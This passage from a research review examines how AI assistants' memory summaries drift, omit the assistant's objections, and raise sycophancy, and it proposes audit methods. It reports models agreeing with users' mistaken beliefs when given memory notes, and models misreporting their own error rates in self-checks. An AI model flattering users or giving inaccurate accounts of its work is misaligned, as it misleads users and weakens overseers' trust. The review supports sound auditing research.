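|---|---|---|
| News interviews | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Product reviews | 8.2% | 11.8% |

Summarization made interviews more positive on balance and reviews more negative, so these figures don't support a general tendency to make texts nicer. Most of the negative shift in reviews came from one model, Phi-3-mini. About 63% of all changes were to neutral, and summaries rarely turned a negative text into a positive one.

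If summaries drift toward neutral, users who mostly bring problems to an assistant would get a more flattering record than their conversations support, and users who mostly report successes would get a less flattering one. The engineer's "failed that course twice" might become "has taken that course twice". One fix that Alessa and colleagues tested makes a model less likely to use negative words, which could remove real failures from a memory store.

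The summaries also resembled the beginning of a text slightly more than its middle or end. If people introduce themselves favorably and admit to problems later, this could make the summaries flattering even if the model didn't favor positive information.

*Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) found that models' news summaries often contain more framing than summaries written by people. Framing here means selective emphasis or omission that shapes how readers interpret events. They measured how often framing occurs, but not whom it favors.

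Experiments on repeated rewriting don't settle whether text becomes more positive or more negative, either. In Acerbi and Stubbersfield's experiment, ChatGPT kept more negative events than positive ones, while in Perez and colleagues' experiment, repeated rephrasing made a furious message calmer. Neither experiment used notes about a user, and no study appears to have measured whether such notes become more flattering as they are repeatedly rewritten.

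### What ChatGPT stored about real people

The memories that ChatGPT stores about real users include plenty that isn't flattering. Dash and colleagues examined entries donated by 65 people, and ChatGPT had created 96% of the entries without an explicit request. One entry mentions a fear of failure, particularly over major career decisions. Another describes a user who feels lonely at times despite having friends and family. A third records that the user had never heard of Gantt charts but has since learned that project managers use them.

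About half of the entries described a mental state, and 73% of those included a wish, preference or goal. A record of what people want may be more flattering than a record of what they have achieved. One entry, for instance, includes the phrase "a strong desire to make meaningful changes in his life". Dash and colleagues didn't measure whether the entries were favorable overall, so these figures are only a reason to check for a flattering slant.

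Their accuracy check would also have missed both kinds of distortion discussed here. They compared entries with the user's messages and earlier memories, but not with the assistant's replies, so they couldn't have seen when an entry left out the assistant's objection. They also started from the entries ChatGPT had stored. Only 2,050 of the 22,971 messages in these conversations led to an entry, and nobody checked whether the rest contained failures that ChatGPT had left out.

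The notes that users can see may also be incomplete. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) gave five commercial assistants personal details about invented people. On average, the memory visible to users contained about 20% less of this information than the assistants had stored.

Users of AI companions complain about unflattering notes that persist. In interviews for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), one person said their companion "still thinks I am very guarded", even after they had spoken openly. Another played out a story in which about two years passed and a character's grades improved, but the AI went back to treating the character as a poor student.

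These complaints are evidence against a slide toward flattery, but people may be quicker to notice an insult than a compliment. That difference could make a record more flattering even if the model made flattering and unflattering errors equally often. If rewriting adds ten of each, and the user deletes one flattering error and six unflattering ones, nine flattering errors and four unflattering ones remain.

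### When the belief stays and the objection goes

There is much stronger evidence that notes can keep a user's belief and omit the assistant's objection to it. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called MIST from 398 questions on science and medicine and 200 moral dilemmas. For each question, a model invented a plausible mistaken belief that would lead someone to a particular wrong answer. Two models then acted out a short conversation in which a user stated the belief and an assistant politely disagreed. In the standard version, the model playing the user was told to persist if challenged.

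The researchers then put the original question to a model under five conditions. The model received no history, the full conversation, or notes that one of three commercial memory systems (mem0, MemOS or Zep) had extracted from the conversation. They measured sycophancy as

S = P(y = u | y₀ = c),

where c is the correct answer, y₀ is the model's answer without any history, y is its answer in the condition being tested, and u is the wrong answer that the user's belief favors. If a model answers 190 questions correctly on its own and switches to the user's answer on 19 of them, S is 10%. The table gives the results for GPT-5.2.

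| What GPT-5.2 received | Sycophancy: science | Sycophancy: moral | Accuracy: moral |
|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 1.3% | 1.0% | 94.8% |
| Full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% | 89.7% |
| Notes from mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% | 55.7% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% | 62.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% | 78.6% |

Each moral question had two possible answers, so GPT-5.2 did little better than guessing when given mem0's notes. The other four models showed the same pattern on moral questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, went from 1.6% to 40.2% with mem0. Memory made no meaningful difference on mathematics problems, which GPT-5.2 nearly always solved.

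In one dilemma, a mother suspects that her baby needs a diaper change. The simulated user agreed that timely changes matter for the baby's skin but argued that a short delay was fine. mem0 stored only that the user thinks it's okay to wait if the baby isn't upset, and the model switched to the wrong answer. The note distorts the conversation by leaving out the user's concession. If the user had conceded nothing, the note would have described the user's view accurately and only omitted the objection to waiting.

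The moral results probably overstate the harm. The source dataset excluded controversial norms, but some of the "wrong" answers are still defensible. In one question, a bully demands everyone's lunch money, and the benchmark counts standing up to the bully as right and running out of the room as wrong. The question is also about what "the user" should do, so a model could reasonably take the user's stated values into account.

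Bensal and colleagues also varied how the conversation went. These are GPT-5.2's sycophancy rates on the moral questions:

| Conversation | Full conversation | mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant agreed with the user | 15.5% | 43.7% | 43.7% | 24.8% |
| Assistant objected, user held firm | 5.3% | 42.1% | 31.0% | 15.7% |
| Assistant objected, user gave way | 0.9% | 6.9% | 5.8% | 6.3% |

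Whether the assistant agreed or objected made almost no difference with mem0, as we would expect if mem0's notes left out the assistant's side. But when the user conceded, the rate fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. If the engineer had replied, "Oh, so antibiotics won't help," the notes would probably have included the correction. The engineer said nothing more about it, though, and MIST doesn't test what happens when a user stops replying.

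The notes could also lead a model to the right answer. When the user was right and GPT-5.2 had initially been wrong on a moral question, mem0's notes changed its answer to the correct one 86.7% of the time. This figure comes from only about ten questions, but it suggests that the notes move the model toward the user's view whether or not that view is correct.

### Is compression to blame?

Bensal and colleagues attribute most of the effect to extraction. To test their suspicion that compression was the cause, they replaced the notes with summaries of the conversation at many lengths. Sycophancy stayed roughly level however short the summaries were, and on moral questions it averaged 57% of the rate with extracted notes. The content of the text therefore seems to have mattered more than its length.

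How the software presents the text also matters. The model received either extracted notes or the full conversation, with either a minimal prompt or one that introduced the text as memories. The table shows sycophancy on the moral questions.

| Text | Minimal prompt | Prompt that calls the text memories |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted notes | 27.7% | 31.2% |
| Full conversation | 12.6% | 21.4% |

Even when the model received the full conversation, including the objections, the rate was 21.4% if the text was labeled as memories. The rate was only about 6% when the same text was presented as an ordinary chat. The record was complete in both cases, so this part of the effect is sycophancy without any distortion of memory.

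They then tried three changes to mem0 and checked that each one preserved its ability to recall facts from long conversations.

| Version | Sycophancy: moral | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|
| mem0 unchanged | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| Warning that memories may be opinions or misconceptions | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| Assistant's messages relabeled as the user's | 20.3% | 75.2% |
| Extraction replaced by a summary of both speakers | 12.8% | 75.7% |

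The summaries were about as short as the extracted notes but led to less sycophancy than any of the three memory systems. This counts against the idea that summarizing a conversation necessarily makes an assistant more agreeable. Sycophancy was still about twice as common with the summaries as with the full conversation.

Relabeling the assistant's messages reduced sycophancy but distorted the record. In one conversation, the user thought a man should break up with his girlfriend by text, and the assistant argued for doing it in person. mem0 then stored both opinions as the user's. The same relabeling might put a note about "conflicting views on antibiotics" in the engineer's record. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) addresses this with an extraction prompt that instructs the model to store information from both speakers, but to present the assistant's contributions as advice or information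 given to the user.

None of these experiments tested repeated summarization. Each set of notes came from one short conversation, and the summaries had no way to reconcile new information with old. Bensal and colleagues expect such summaries to get worse as histories grow and stored claims start to conflict. Later passes could also bring back the original problem. A model that has to shorten "the engineer asked for antibiotics, and the assistant explained that they don't work on viruses" might well drop the explanation, because the notes are meant to be about the user.

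### Agreement that doesn't depend on a distorted record

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) tested profiles of real people. For two weeks, 38 students in the US used a chatbot for their everyday questions. Their conversations averaged about 34,000 tokens each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum, where readers had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

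The models answered with no history, with a student's full conversations, or with a memory profile written from those conversations. The table shows changes in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic replies, no history | Change with conversations | Change with profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
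| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

For three of the models, a profile increased agreement much more than the conversations it came from did. A model had built each profile by reading the conversations in chunks of 5,000 tokens and rewriting the profile after each chunk, so an average student's profile went through about seven passes. The profiles may have become flattering along the way, but Jain and colleagues don't report comparing them with the conversations.

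They suspect that the instructions, rather than the personal details, increased agreement. The prompt that supplied the profile also told the model to use the person's personality traits in its answer, while the full conversations came without that instruction. Two other results suggest that personal details weren't the main cause. In the two models tested for this, the increase didn't depend significantly on how accurately the model had understood the student's personality. And for three models, adding unrelated conversations with no details about the student raised agreement by 5 to 15 points. Giving a model another student's profile with the same instructions would help separate the two explanations.

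Understanding the user better sometimes leads a model to mirror them more. The students also rated how closely two models' explanations of government policy matched their own political views. Access to a student's conversations made no significant difference on average, but the match was closer when the model had inferred the student's politics accurately.

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared systems that build and update memories with plain retrieval, which looks up relevant information without maintaining such memories. Some questions contained a false statement related to the user's profile, and others invited the model to take the user's side in a moral or social dilemma. A judge model scored each answer from 0 (fully sycophantic) to 100 (fully resistant). The table averages the scores of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two Qwen3 models.

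| Memory | Resistance to false statements | Resistance to taking the user's side |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88 | 89 |
| Plain retrieval | 54 | 58 |
| mem0 | 52 | 58 |
| MemU | 47 | 52 |
| MemOS | 49 | 55 |

Most of the drop already occurred with plain retrieval, and the other systems scored at most 7 points lower. Retrieval can also be one-sided, since it may find a user's remark without the objection that followed. But Hu and colleagues also found that models gave retrieved memories more than twice as much attention, per token, as the user's question. An assistant that kept only the engineer's exact words could therefore still agree with them too readily.

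## How to detect distortion in a memory store

An assistant's replies don't reliably show what is in its notes, so detecting distortion requires comparing the stored text with the raw record. There are several ways to do this, and each misses errors that another would catch.

### Checking claims in both directions

The most direct method is to compare the memory with the raw record in both directions. A checker, either a person or a model, splits the memory into single claims and looks for support for each one in the raw record, to find claims that the summarizing model invented or changed. The checker then lists the facts in the raw record and looks for each one in the memory, to find any that were lost.

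Suppose the engineer's store contains this before a summarization pass: "Retired army engineer. Mostly knits. Mildly prefers tea. Discouraged after failing a course twice. Asked for antibiotics for a cold and was told they don't work on viruses. Never more than seven bullet points. Lives in Lyon." After the pass, it contains this: "Retired army engineer living in Lyon. Loves tea. Discouraged after failing a course twice. Believes antibiotics cure colds. Never more than seven bullet points." The table lists the checks on the second version.

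| Subject | Memory after the pass | Does the raw record support the claim? | Is the recorded fact still in the memory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career | Retired army engineer | Yes | Yes |
| Hobby | Nothing | No claim to check | Missing |
| Tea | Loves it | No | Altered |
| Course | Failed it twice | Yes | Yes |
| Mood | Discouraged | No | No fact to check |
| Antibiotics | Believes they cure colds | No | Altered |
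| Lists | At most seven bullet points | Yes | Yes |
| Home | Lyon | Yes | Yes |

Detecting distortion in a memory store takes two checks against the original conversations. The first finds stored memories that the conversations don't support, such as a mood the user never expressed. The second finds facts from the conversations that are missing from the store, such as a hobby the user mentioned. Without the second check, an empty store would get a perfect score.

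The result also depends on how the checker splits the text into claims. "Discouraged after failing a course twice" contains one supported and one unsupported claim, and a checker that treats it as a single claim may accept it because half of it is true. Even if the text is split carefully, checking each claim separately misses what the whole text implies, such as that engineering is still this person's main interest.

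In *HaluMem*, Chen and colleagues measured both how many of the expected facts memory systems stored and how accurate the stored entries were. On the shorter dataset, mem0 stored 43% of the facts it should have and MemOS stored 74%, but their stored entries had nearly the same accuracy scores, 61% and 60%. Checking only the stored entries would therefore have made the two systems look alike. Some entries that lowered the accuracy scores may have been irrelevant rather than false, because the test was also meant to penalize irrelevant memories.

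A larger store isn't necessarily more complete. In *Beyond Downstream QA* (2026), the share of claims that a memory system missed rose from 58% on the easiest material to 88% on the hardest. Over the same range, the number of facts in its store rose from 9.1 to 20.7, because the system split the information it kept into many small, overlapping entries.

When a store is too large to read in full, the checker has to search it, and a poor search makes some stored facts look lost. *EvalMem* (2026), a framework for diagnosing memory systems, found that a search based only on the test question missed 29.8% of the facts that were in the store, while a more persistent search that also used the original evidence missed 4.4%. At those rates, if a store contained 90 of 100 facts, the checker would count about 37 as lost with the first search and about 14 with the second, when the true number was 10.

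### Asking the same questions before and after a pass

The second method uses a fixed list of questions. The tester writes the correct answers from the raw record, then has a model answer from the store before and after each pass. Some of the correct answers should be "the record doesn't say", because otherwise the list can't expose inventions. Here is the same pass again:

| Question | Correct answer | Before the pass | After the pass |
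|---|---|---|---|
| What does the user mostly do? | Knits | Knits | Not stated |
| How much does the user like tea? | Mild preference | Mild preference | Loves it |
| How does the user feel about the course? | The record doesn't say | Discouraged | Discouraged |
| Does the user now think antibiotics cure colds? | The record doesn't say | Not stated | Yes |
| How long can a list be? | Seven points | Seven points | Seven points |

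The number of correct answers falls from four to one, and the table shows that three of the errors first appeared in this pass. The error about the course was already there, so a tester who only compared the two sets of answers would miss it. Testers will also miss errors in any claim they don't think to ask about, such as one about the user's mood, so this method is better at dating known kinds of errors than at discovering new ones.

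Questions also work when the tester can't see the stored text. *MemDerive* (2026) follows a wrong answer with questions about each fact the answer needed, using 2,818 follow-ups for 1,029 original questions. Suppose the assistant recommends wool shops in the wrong city. If it correctly answers "Where do I live?", it has the fact but failed to use it. If it can't answer, either the store lacks the fact or the software can't find it. The tester should also ask a model with no memory the same questions, because some preferences are easy to guess.

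### Planting facts and following them

A tester can also put known facts into a conversation and look for them after every summarization pass. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this to study privacy, inserting three sentences, such as "my private session token is XQ7-VIOLET-3829", into each of 500 chat histories. There are billions of possible codes, so a model that reproduces an inserted one must have got it from memory. A text search can detect the code without a judge.

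Tests that plant strange facts, such as codes, give different results from tests that use ordinary ones. When Gemma 3 12B stored key facts instead of the raw messages, recovery of the codes fell from 73% to 29%, while correct answers to ordinary questions about the user fell only from 57% to 52%. A tester who relied on the codes would greatly overestimate how much useful information the summaries lost. The text search also counts a code with one wrong digit as missing, so it can't distinguish loss from distortion. A test for distortion should use ordinary planted facts that a model might plausibly distort, such as a mild preference or a guess marked as a guess.

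Testers can plant errors as well as facts. In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) changed a value in a stored record, let the rest of the conversation and its updates run, and then asked about that value. Because rerunning a conversation can change a model's answers even if no fact has changed, they ran each test again with a harmless edit that only reordered the sentences of the same records.

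Of the 133 wrong values planted, 80% were still in memory at the end of the conversation. The final answer was wrong in 45% of these cases, compared with 2% after the harmless edit. A planted error raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when nothing else in memory supported the right answer, and by 10 points when something did. A remark that the user made only once, like the engineer's about tea, has no such support. These tests used a fairly small open model and conversations that included images, so the rates may differ for other assistants.

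### Measuring the distance between texts

Lam and colleagues propose measuring drift with *embeddings*. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar content get similar lists. If E(M) is the embedding of the memory and E(K) that of the raw record, the drift is

δ = 1 − sim(E(M), E(K)),

where sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists point in exactly the same direction. This is cheap and needs no questions or judge, but Lam and colleagues present it as a proposal and don't test it.

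A very simple embedding, which just counts words, shows the problem. "Antibiotics do not work on viruses" has six words, five of which also appear in "Antibiotics do work on viruses". The similarity is 5/√(6 × 5), or 0.91, although the sentences contradict each other. In a store of 200 different words, the effect almost disappears:

| Change to a 200-word store | Distance from the original |
|---|---|
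| Drop "not" from one sentence | 0.0025 |
| Replace "mildly" with "strongly" | 0.005 |
| Delete a trivial remark of five words | 0.013 |

Deleting the trivial remark changes the score five times as much as reversing a fact. Modern embeddings take context into account and may respond more strongly to "not", but how strongly depends on the model, so a tester would have to check. A tester also can't tell from a single score for the whole store which claim changed. A faithful summary that omits a lot could be further from the raw record than an unfaithful one that omits little.

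Lam and colleagues argue that drift stays bounded if the system corrects its memory against an unaltered log every N passes. If each pass adds at most ε to the distance, the total stays below roughly N × ε plus whatever error the correction leaves, no matter how many passes follow. But a dropped "not" could still fall within even a tight limit, so the measure seems more useful for detecting the sudden collapse of a store than for catching such errors.

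### Comparing versions and tracing sources

If the software saves every version of the store, a tester can compare each one with the version before it and check what new information justified each change. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao and Zhao, 2026) gives an example in which a very small model overwrote a fact about a car with an unrelated preference about hiking. Nothing looks wrong in the resulting store, which contains a valid note about hiking. Comparing the versions reveals the mistake, because the new information about hiking did not justify deleting the fact about the car.

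Provenance lets a checker trace a claim to its source. Sun and colleagues recommend labelling each piece of stored information as stated by the user, inferred with a link to the evidence, or generated without evidence. If "loves tea" links to the January conversation, a checker can find the engineer's actual words. The link doesn't show that those words support the claim, so somebody still has to read them. A label can also be wrong if the same model made the inference and wrote the label.

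Comparing versions can't reveal an error that was in the first one. If the first note wrongly recorded that the user "loves tea", every later version will match it. Jiang and colleagues found the same limit in their system, which looks for faults by searching the current and earlier versions of each record. When all the versions contain the same wrong value, the search treats that value as confirmed.

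### Which step caused the error?

To fix a wrong memory store, a developer needs to know which step caused the errors. *HaluMem* scores extraction, updating and answering separately, and it found that most update errors were missed updates rather than wrong ones. Of the updates that mem0 should have made, it got 25.5% right and 0.45% wrong, and it missed 74%. A low share of wrong updates can be misleading when a system makes few updates. Memobase, another system, got only 0.55% wrong, but it got only 5.2% right, so about one in ten of the updates it made was wrong.

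Later benchmarks also test the search for relevant notes as a separate step, and their results differ on where most errors arise. *EvalMem* tests whether the fact is in the store, whether the system's own search returns it in usable form, and whether the model can answer when given the right evidence. Across seven systems on one standard set of conversations, search problems contributed to wrong answers on 22.1% of questions, storage problems on 7.7% and answering problems on 6.5%. In *MemSyco-Bench*, 61% to 62% of the errors in three systems came after the search had found the relevant memory. The results probably differ because *MemSyco-Bench* includes questions where the assistant should set aside an old memory.

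Both benchmarks start from wrong answers, so they count a distortion only if a question exposes it. In *EvalMem*, a wrong stored value contributed to an error on 1.3% of questions. That figure isn't comparable with the roughly 40% that mem0's entries lost in *HaluMem*, which scored the entries themselves. But a developer who looks only at failed answers could conclude from a figure this low that distortion hardly matters.

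### Can a model check its own notes?

The simplest way to check a text for distortion is to ask the model that wrote it. Sun and colleagues tested this in MirageBench by having each of the twelve models list the claims it had made about the user and mark those that were stereotyped or had no basis. The table compares the reports from five of the models with the judge's findings.

| Model | Over-inference it reported | Over-inference the judge found |
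|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.0% | 48.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 20.1% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.4% | 38.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 58.2% | 43.1% |

Across all twelve models, the rank correlation between reported and actual problem rates was −0.60, on a scale from −1 (opposite rankings) to 1 (identical rankings). Models that reported fewer problems therefore tended to have more. But the 95% interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06, so there may be no relationship at all, and without Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o mini the correlation would be only about −0.33. These results don't support choosing a model because it reports few errors. Sun and colleagues suggest that the self-reports mainly reflect how strictly each model applies the labels.

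Self-checking is more useful for comparing responses from the same model. Sun and colleagues measured this with the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Suppose the judge finds more over-inference than usual in one of a model's responses and less than usual in another. The AUROC is the probability that the model's own report gives the first response a higher rate. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. The scores ranged from 0.58 for Qwen3-8B to 0.83 for Qwen3.6 Plus.

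These scores are for whole responses. The model and the judge split each response into different claims, so Sun and colleagues couldn't match individual claims between the two. An assistant could reasonably use self-checks to decide which notes to review first, but the results don't show that it could safely use them to delete individual claims.

Self-checking is least reliable when the error looks like evidence. When Jiang and colleagues had a model look for the planted wrong values without telling it that its answer was wrong, it found no problem in two thirds of cases. Automatic repair can also introduce errors. In their main test, a smaller model corrected 94 of its 467 wrong answers but made 44 of its 1,244 right answers wrong.

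As part of their benchmark, COMPACT-Bench, Colaco and Lahjouji propose two tests of whether a system can identify the facts that compaction has removed or altered. In the *loss-attribution* test, the system predicts which facts it still has, and the tester then asks about each one. If the system predicts that it still has 70 of 100 facts but answers only 50 of those 70 correctly, it has lost or altered the other 20 without detecting the change.

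In the *confidence* test, the system gives a probability with each answer. Its confidence is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. A well-calibrated assistant could admit doubt or check the raw record when its confidence was low. It would have difficulty recognizing a hardened preference, because a store that reads "loves tea" doesn't show that the user's preference was originally mild.

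Colaco and Lahjouji did not run either test. Their experiment with archived text was closer to a third part of the proposal, which tests whether a system can recover what it dropped. They also recommend questions that avoid the wording of the original fact, because shared words make the fact easier to find.

### When the judge makes the same assumptions

Most of these methods can use a model as the judge, so their results depend on how well the model agrees with people. In MirageBench, Sun and colleagues found that the judge and a human annotator agreed 95% of the time, which is a Cohen's kappa of 0.90 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Liu and Zhao's checks of real memory entries did far worse, accepting at least 59% of the unsupported ones. MirageBench was probably easier to judge because the evidence was only three short remarks.

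Other forms of validation are weaker evidence that a judge is accurate. Chen and colleagues had people rate 700 *HaluMem* sessions, and the raters found 95.7% of the material correct, but they were checking the test data, not GPT-4o's scores. *EvalMem* repeated its diagnosis five times and got almost the same results each time, but a judge with a consistent bias would also give consistent results.

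A bias that the judge shares with the rewriter is especially troublesome because it can hide drift. Suppose a store contains 100 distortions, 60 toward the rewriter's defaults and 40 away from them. A judge with the same defaults is more likely to accept the first kind as accurate, so it misses 40% of them but only 10% of the second kind. It then reports 36 distortions in each direction, which makes the drift look like noise.

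One remedy is to have people check a random sample of claims, including ones that the judge accepted. For MirageBench, an annotator checked 100 claims from each of the judge's four categories. The annotator found no over-inferences among the claims that the judge had labelled grounded, but found 14 among the 100 it had labelled reasonable. The annotator also accepted six of the 100 that the judge had labelled stereotypes. Applying the rates from this sample to all the claims raises the estimated over-inference from 41.6% to about 45.5%. Checking only the claims that the judge had flagged would have lowered the estimate instead.

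People have stereotypes too, so a second annotator may not be enough. Asking annotators to point to the words that support each claim would make them less likely to accept "disciplined" just because it sounds right for a retired soldier.

Another remedy is to use judges from different model families. Sun and colleagues used a Claude model as the judge, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the second-lowest rate of over-inference among the models it scored. That result may be fair, but only a second judge from another company could help rule out bias toward Claude models, and the study leaves that check to future work. More judges help only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If three judges each independently accept a false claim 30% of the time, all three will accept it only 2.7% of the time. If they all learned the same stereotype from similar training text, the figure could be as high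 as 30%.

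## How to design an audit

Checking a memory store against the raw record shows which notes are wrong. To find out whether repeated rewriting caused the errors, researchers need an experiment that compares it with a single summary, which might contain the same errors. They also have to rule out simpler explanations. For example, a model might omit that an engineer knits because it is a minor detail, not because the engineer is a retired soldier.

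### Matched records

The experiment starts with pairs of invented users whose records differ in one attribute, as Rickman's gender-swapped care notes do. The retired army engineer is paired with a retired primary school teacher who makes identical remarks.

Each record should contain equal numbers of facts that fit the stereotype and facts that contradict it. Suppose volunteers judge beforehand that 20 facts are more typical of a retired engineer and another 20 are more typical of a retired teacher, and both users' records contain all 40. A remark about knitting then contradicts the stereotype in the engineer's record but fits it in the teacher's. If the remark survives in 50% of the engineer's memory stores and 70% of the teacher's, its wording can't explain the difference, because it is the same in both records.

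To test the other two directions, researchers change the remark instead of the user.

| Suspected direction | What differs within a pair | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Toward stereotypes | Both users knit, but one is a retired soldier and the other a retired teacher | Knitting survives more often for the teacher |
| Toward the model's defaults | One user wants at most seven bullet points and the other at most ten, the model's usual number | Seven becomes ten more often than ten becomes seven |
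| Toward a flattering picture | One user failed a course twice and the other passed it with top marks | The failure disappears or gets milder more often than the success |

### Four ways to update the notes

All 40 facts go into the first conversation, and later conversations don't mention them, so every fact goes through the same number of rewrites. The researchers then run ten updates for each user in four conditions, with the same size limit for every summary.

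| Arm | What the model receives at each update |
|---|---|
| Chain | Its previous summary and the newest conversation |
| Fresh summary | All the raw conversations so far |
| Idle chain | Its previous summary, with no new conversation |
| No memory | Nothing, so it answers the test questions by guessing |

Comparing the chain with the fresh summaries isolates the effect of rewriting earlier output, while comparing it with the idle chain isolates the effect of adding new conversations. The next table uses invented figures to show why an audit needs both comparisons. The figures give the percentage-point gap, after ten updates, between the survival rates of facts that fit the stereotype and facts that contradict it.

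| Explanation | Chain | Fresh summary | Idle chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every rewrite adds a small bias | 20 | 3 | 20 |
| The first summary is biased and later ones copy it | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| The model sacrifices contrary facts when space runs out | 20 | 20 | 3 |
| The model loses contrary facts when it merges new material into old notes | 20 | 3 | 3 |

Real results would be less clear-cut. To write a fresh summary, the model must also read much more text, which could make it miss facts, so the whole history should fit comfortably in the context window.

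The no-memory arm shows how often the model gets an answer right without remembering it. If a store retains a share m of the facts, and the model guesses a share g of the missing ones correctly, its accuracy is

a = m + (1 − m) g, so m = (a − g) / (1 − g).

Suppose the store retains 60% of stereotypical facts and 60% of other facts, and the model can guess half of the missing stereotypical facts but only a tenth of the missing others. Its accuracy will be 80% on stereotypical facts and 64% on the rest, a gap of 16 points even though both kinds were lost at the same rate. Guessing also matters in practice, as Dennis and colleagues showed for users' working preferences. This calculation assumes that the surviving notes don't help the model guess, but they often will, so researchers should also read the stored text.

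The guesses also give researchers a record of the model's defaults before they run any chains.

Every arm should use the same scripted conversations. A second version of the experiment could let a simulated user respond freely, to see whether feedback between the notes and the conversations makes the drift worse.

Researchers also need to repeat each chain, since a model can write a different summary each time. They should try several models and at least three memory prompts, such as one that asks for a list of facts, one that asks for a portrait of the user and one that stresses accuracy. Each added combination makes a false positive more likely. Testing three directions with four models and three prompts makes 36 tests, and if there were no drift anywhere, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% level would be about 84% (assuming independent tests). Researchers should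 therefore publish the directions, the main comparison and the passes they will test before they see any results.

### How many facts and how many users

Suppose that each pass keeps 97% of the remaining facts that fit the stereotype and 94% of those that contradict it. After t passes, the surviving shares are 0.97ᵗ and 0.94ᵗ. To detect a difference between two shares p₁ and p₂, an audit needs about

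n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

facts of each kind. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning that the audit would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. After one pass, n is 7.84 × 0.0855 / 0.0009, or about 750.

| Passes | Fitting facts left | Contradicting facts left | Gap in points | Facts needed of each kind |
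|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 94% | 3 | 750 |
| 3 | 91% | 83% | 8 | 260 |
| 10 | 74% | 54% | 20 | 90 |
| 20 | 54% | 29% | 25 | 55 |
| 100 | 5% | 0.2% | 5 | 180 |

The bias becomes easier to detect over about the first 22 passes, as the gap between the two kinds of fact widens. The gap then shrinks because few facts of either kind are left. An audit of only the hundredth pass could miss a bias that had shaped the memory store for months. Testing at several passes reduces that risk and helps distinguish drift from a bias in the first summary.

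These figures assume that facts survive or disappear independently, but the facts in one user's store go through the same rewrites. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) tracked eight facts in each of 18 simulated histories. When GPT-6 Luna rewrote a summary after every conversation, it lost 56% of the facts on average, with a standard deviation of 30 points between histories. Independent losses would have produced only about 18 points. With mem0, which stores separate entries, the standard deviation was 11 points, close to the 10 expected from independent losses. Rewriting the whole text seems to make facts survive or disappear together, although some of the variation may come from differences between the simulated users. In one extreme case, GPT-4o mini deleted 86 notes from its notebook in a single update and left five.

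The usual correction for correlated facts multiplies the number of facts needed by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of facts of each kind per user and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. The spread for GPT-6 Luna implies a ρ of about 0.27. With 20 facts of each kind per user, the audit would need about six times as many facts, which means around 230 users instead of 38 after one pass and 27 instead of 5 after ten. The audit may need fewer users than this, because when researchers compare the two kinds of fact within the same store, a collapse that wipes out both partly cancels out.

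Adding new users improves an audit more than running extra chains. Running the engineer's record through 100 chains would give a precise estimate for that record, but it wouldn't show how the results vary between users.

### Following a store over time

Zhu and colleagues call the decline of a long-running AI system "aging". Their benchmark already has several features an audit needs. Each main history has 50 conversations. The user states all the basic facts in the first eight, and the researchers ask the same questions at ten checkpoints. They freeze the memory while asking, so the questions can't change it, and they score the answers by fixed rules without a judge model.

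The table shows the share of facts missing from memory after 50 conversations.

| Memory | GPT-4o mini | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One summary, rewritten every time | 88% | 56% | 22% | 60% |
| A notebook of separate notes, which the model edits | 76% | 9% | 17% | 1% |
| mem0 | 10% | 8% | 14% | 24% |
| Raw conversations | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An audit should shuffle the order of the facts, because otherwise facts lost because of their position could look like evidence of a bias against certain content. The two strongest models lost few facts when they could edit separate notes, and more than half when they had to rewrite a summary. But the summary was also limited to about 2% of the length of the history, and if the model exceeded that limit twice, the software cut off the end. In one history, the line about the user's favorite cosmetics brand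 moved from 40% of the way through the summary to 93%, then disappeared during a run of updates in which the software had cut the text.

The benchmark also tests what happens when a company changes models. At conversation 30, another model takes over the existing notes, while a paired run continues with the original model. In a system that kept the latest conversation word for word and summarized the rest, retention of early facts was 64 points lower when the newer Haiku 5.5 took over notes written by Claude Haiku 4.5 than when Haiku 4.5 continued. In other cases the change made little difference or helped. An audit that tests only one model could miss such losses.

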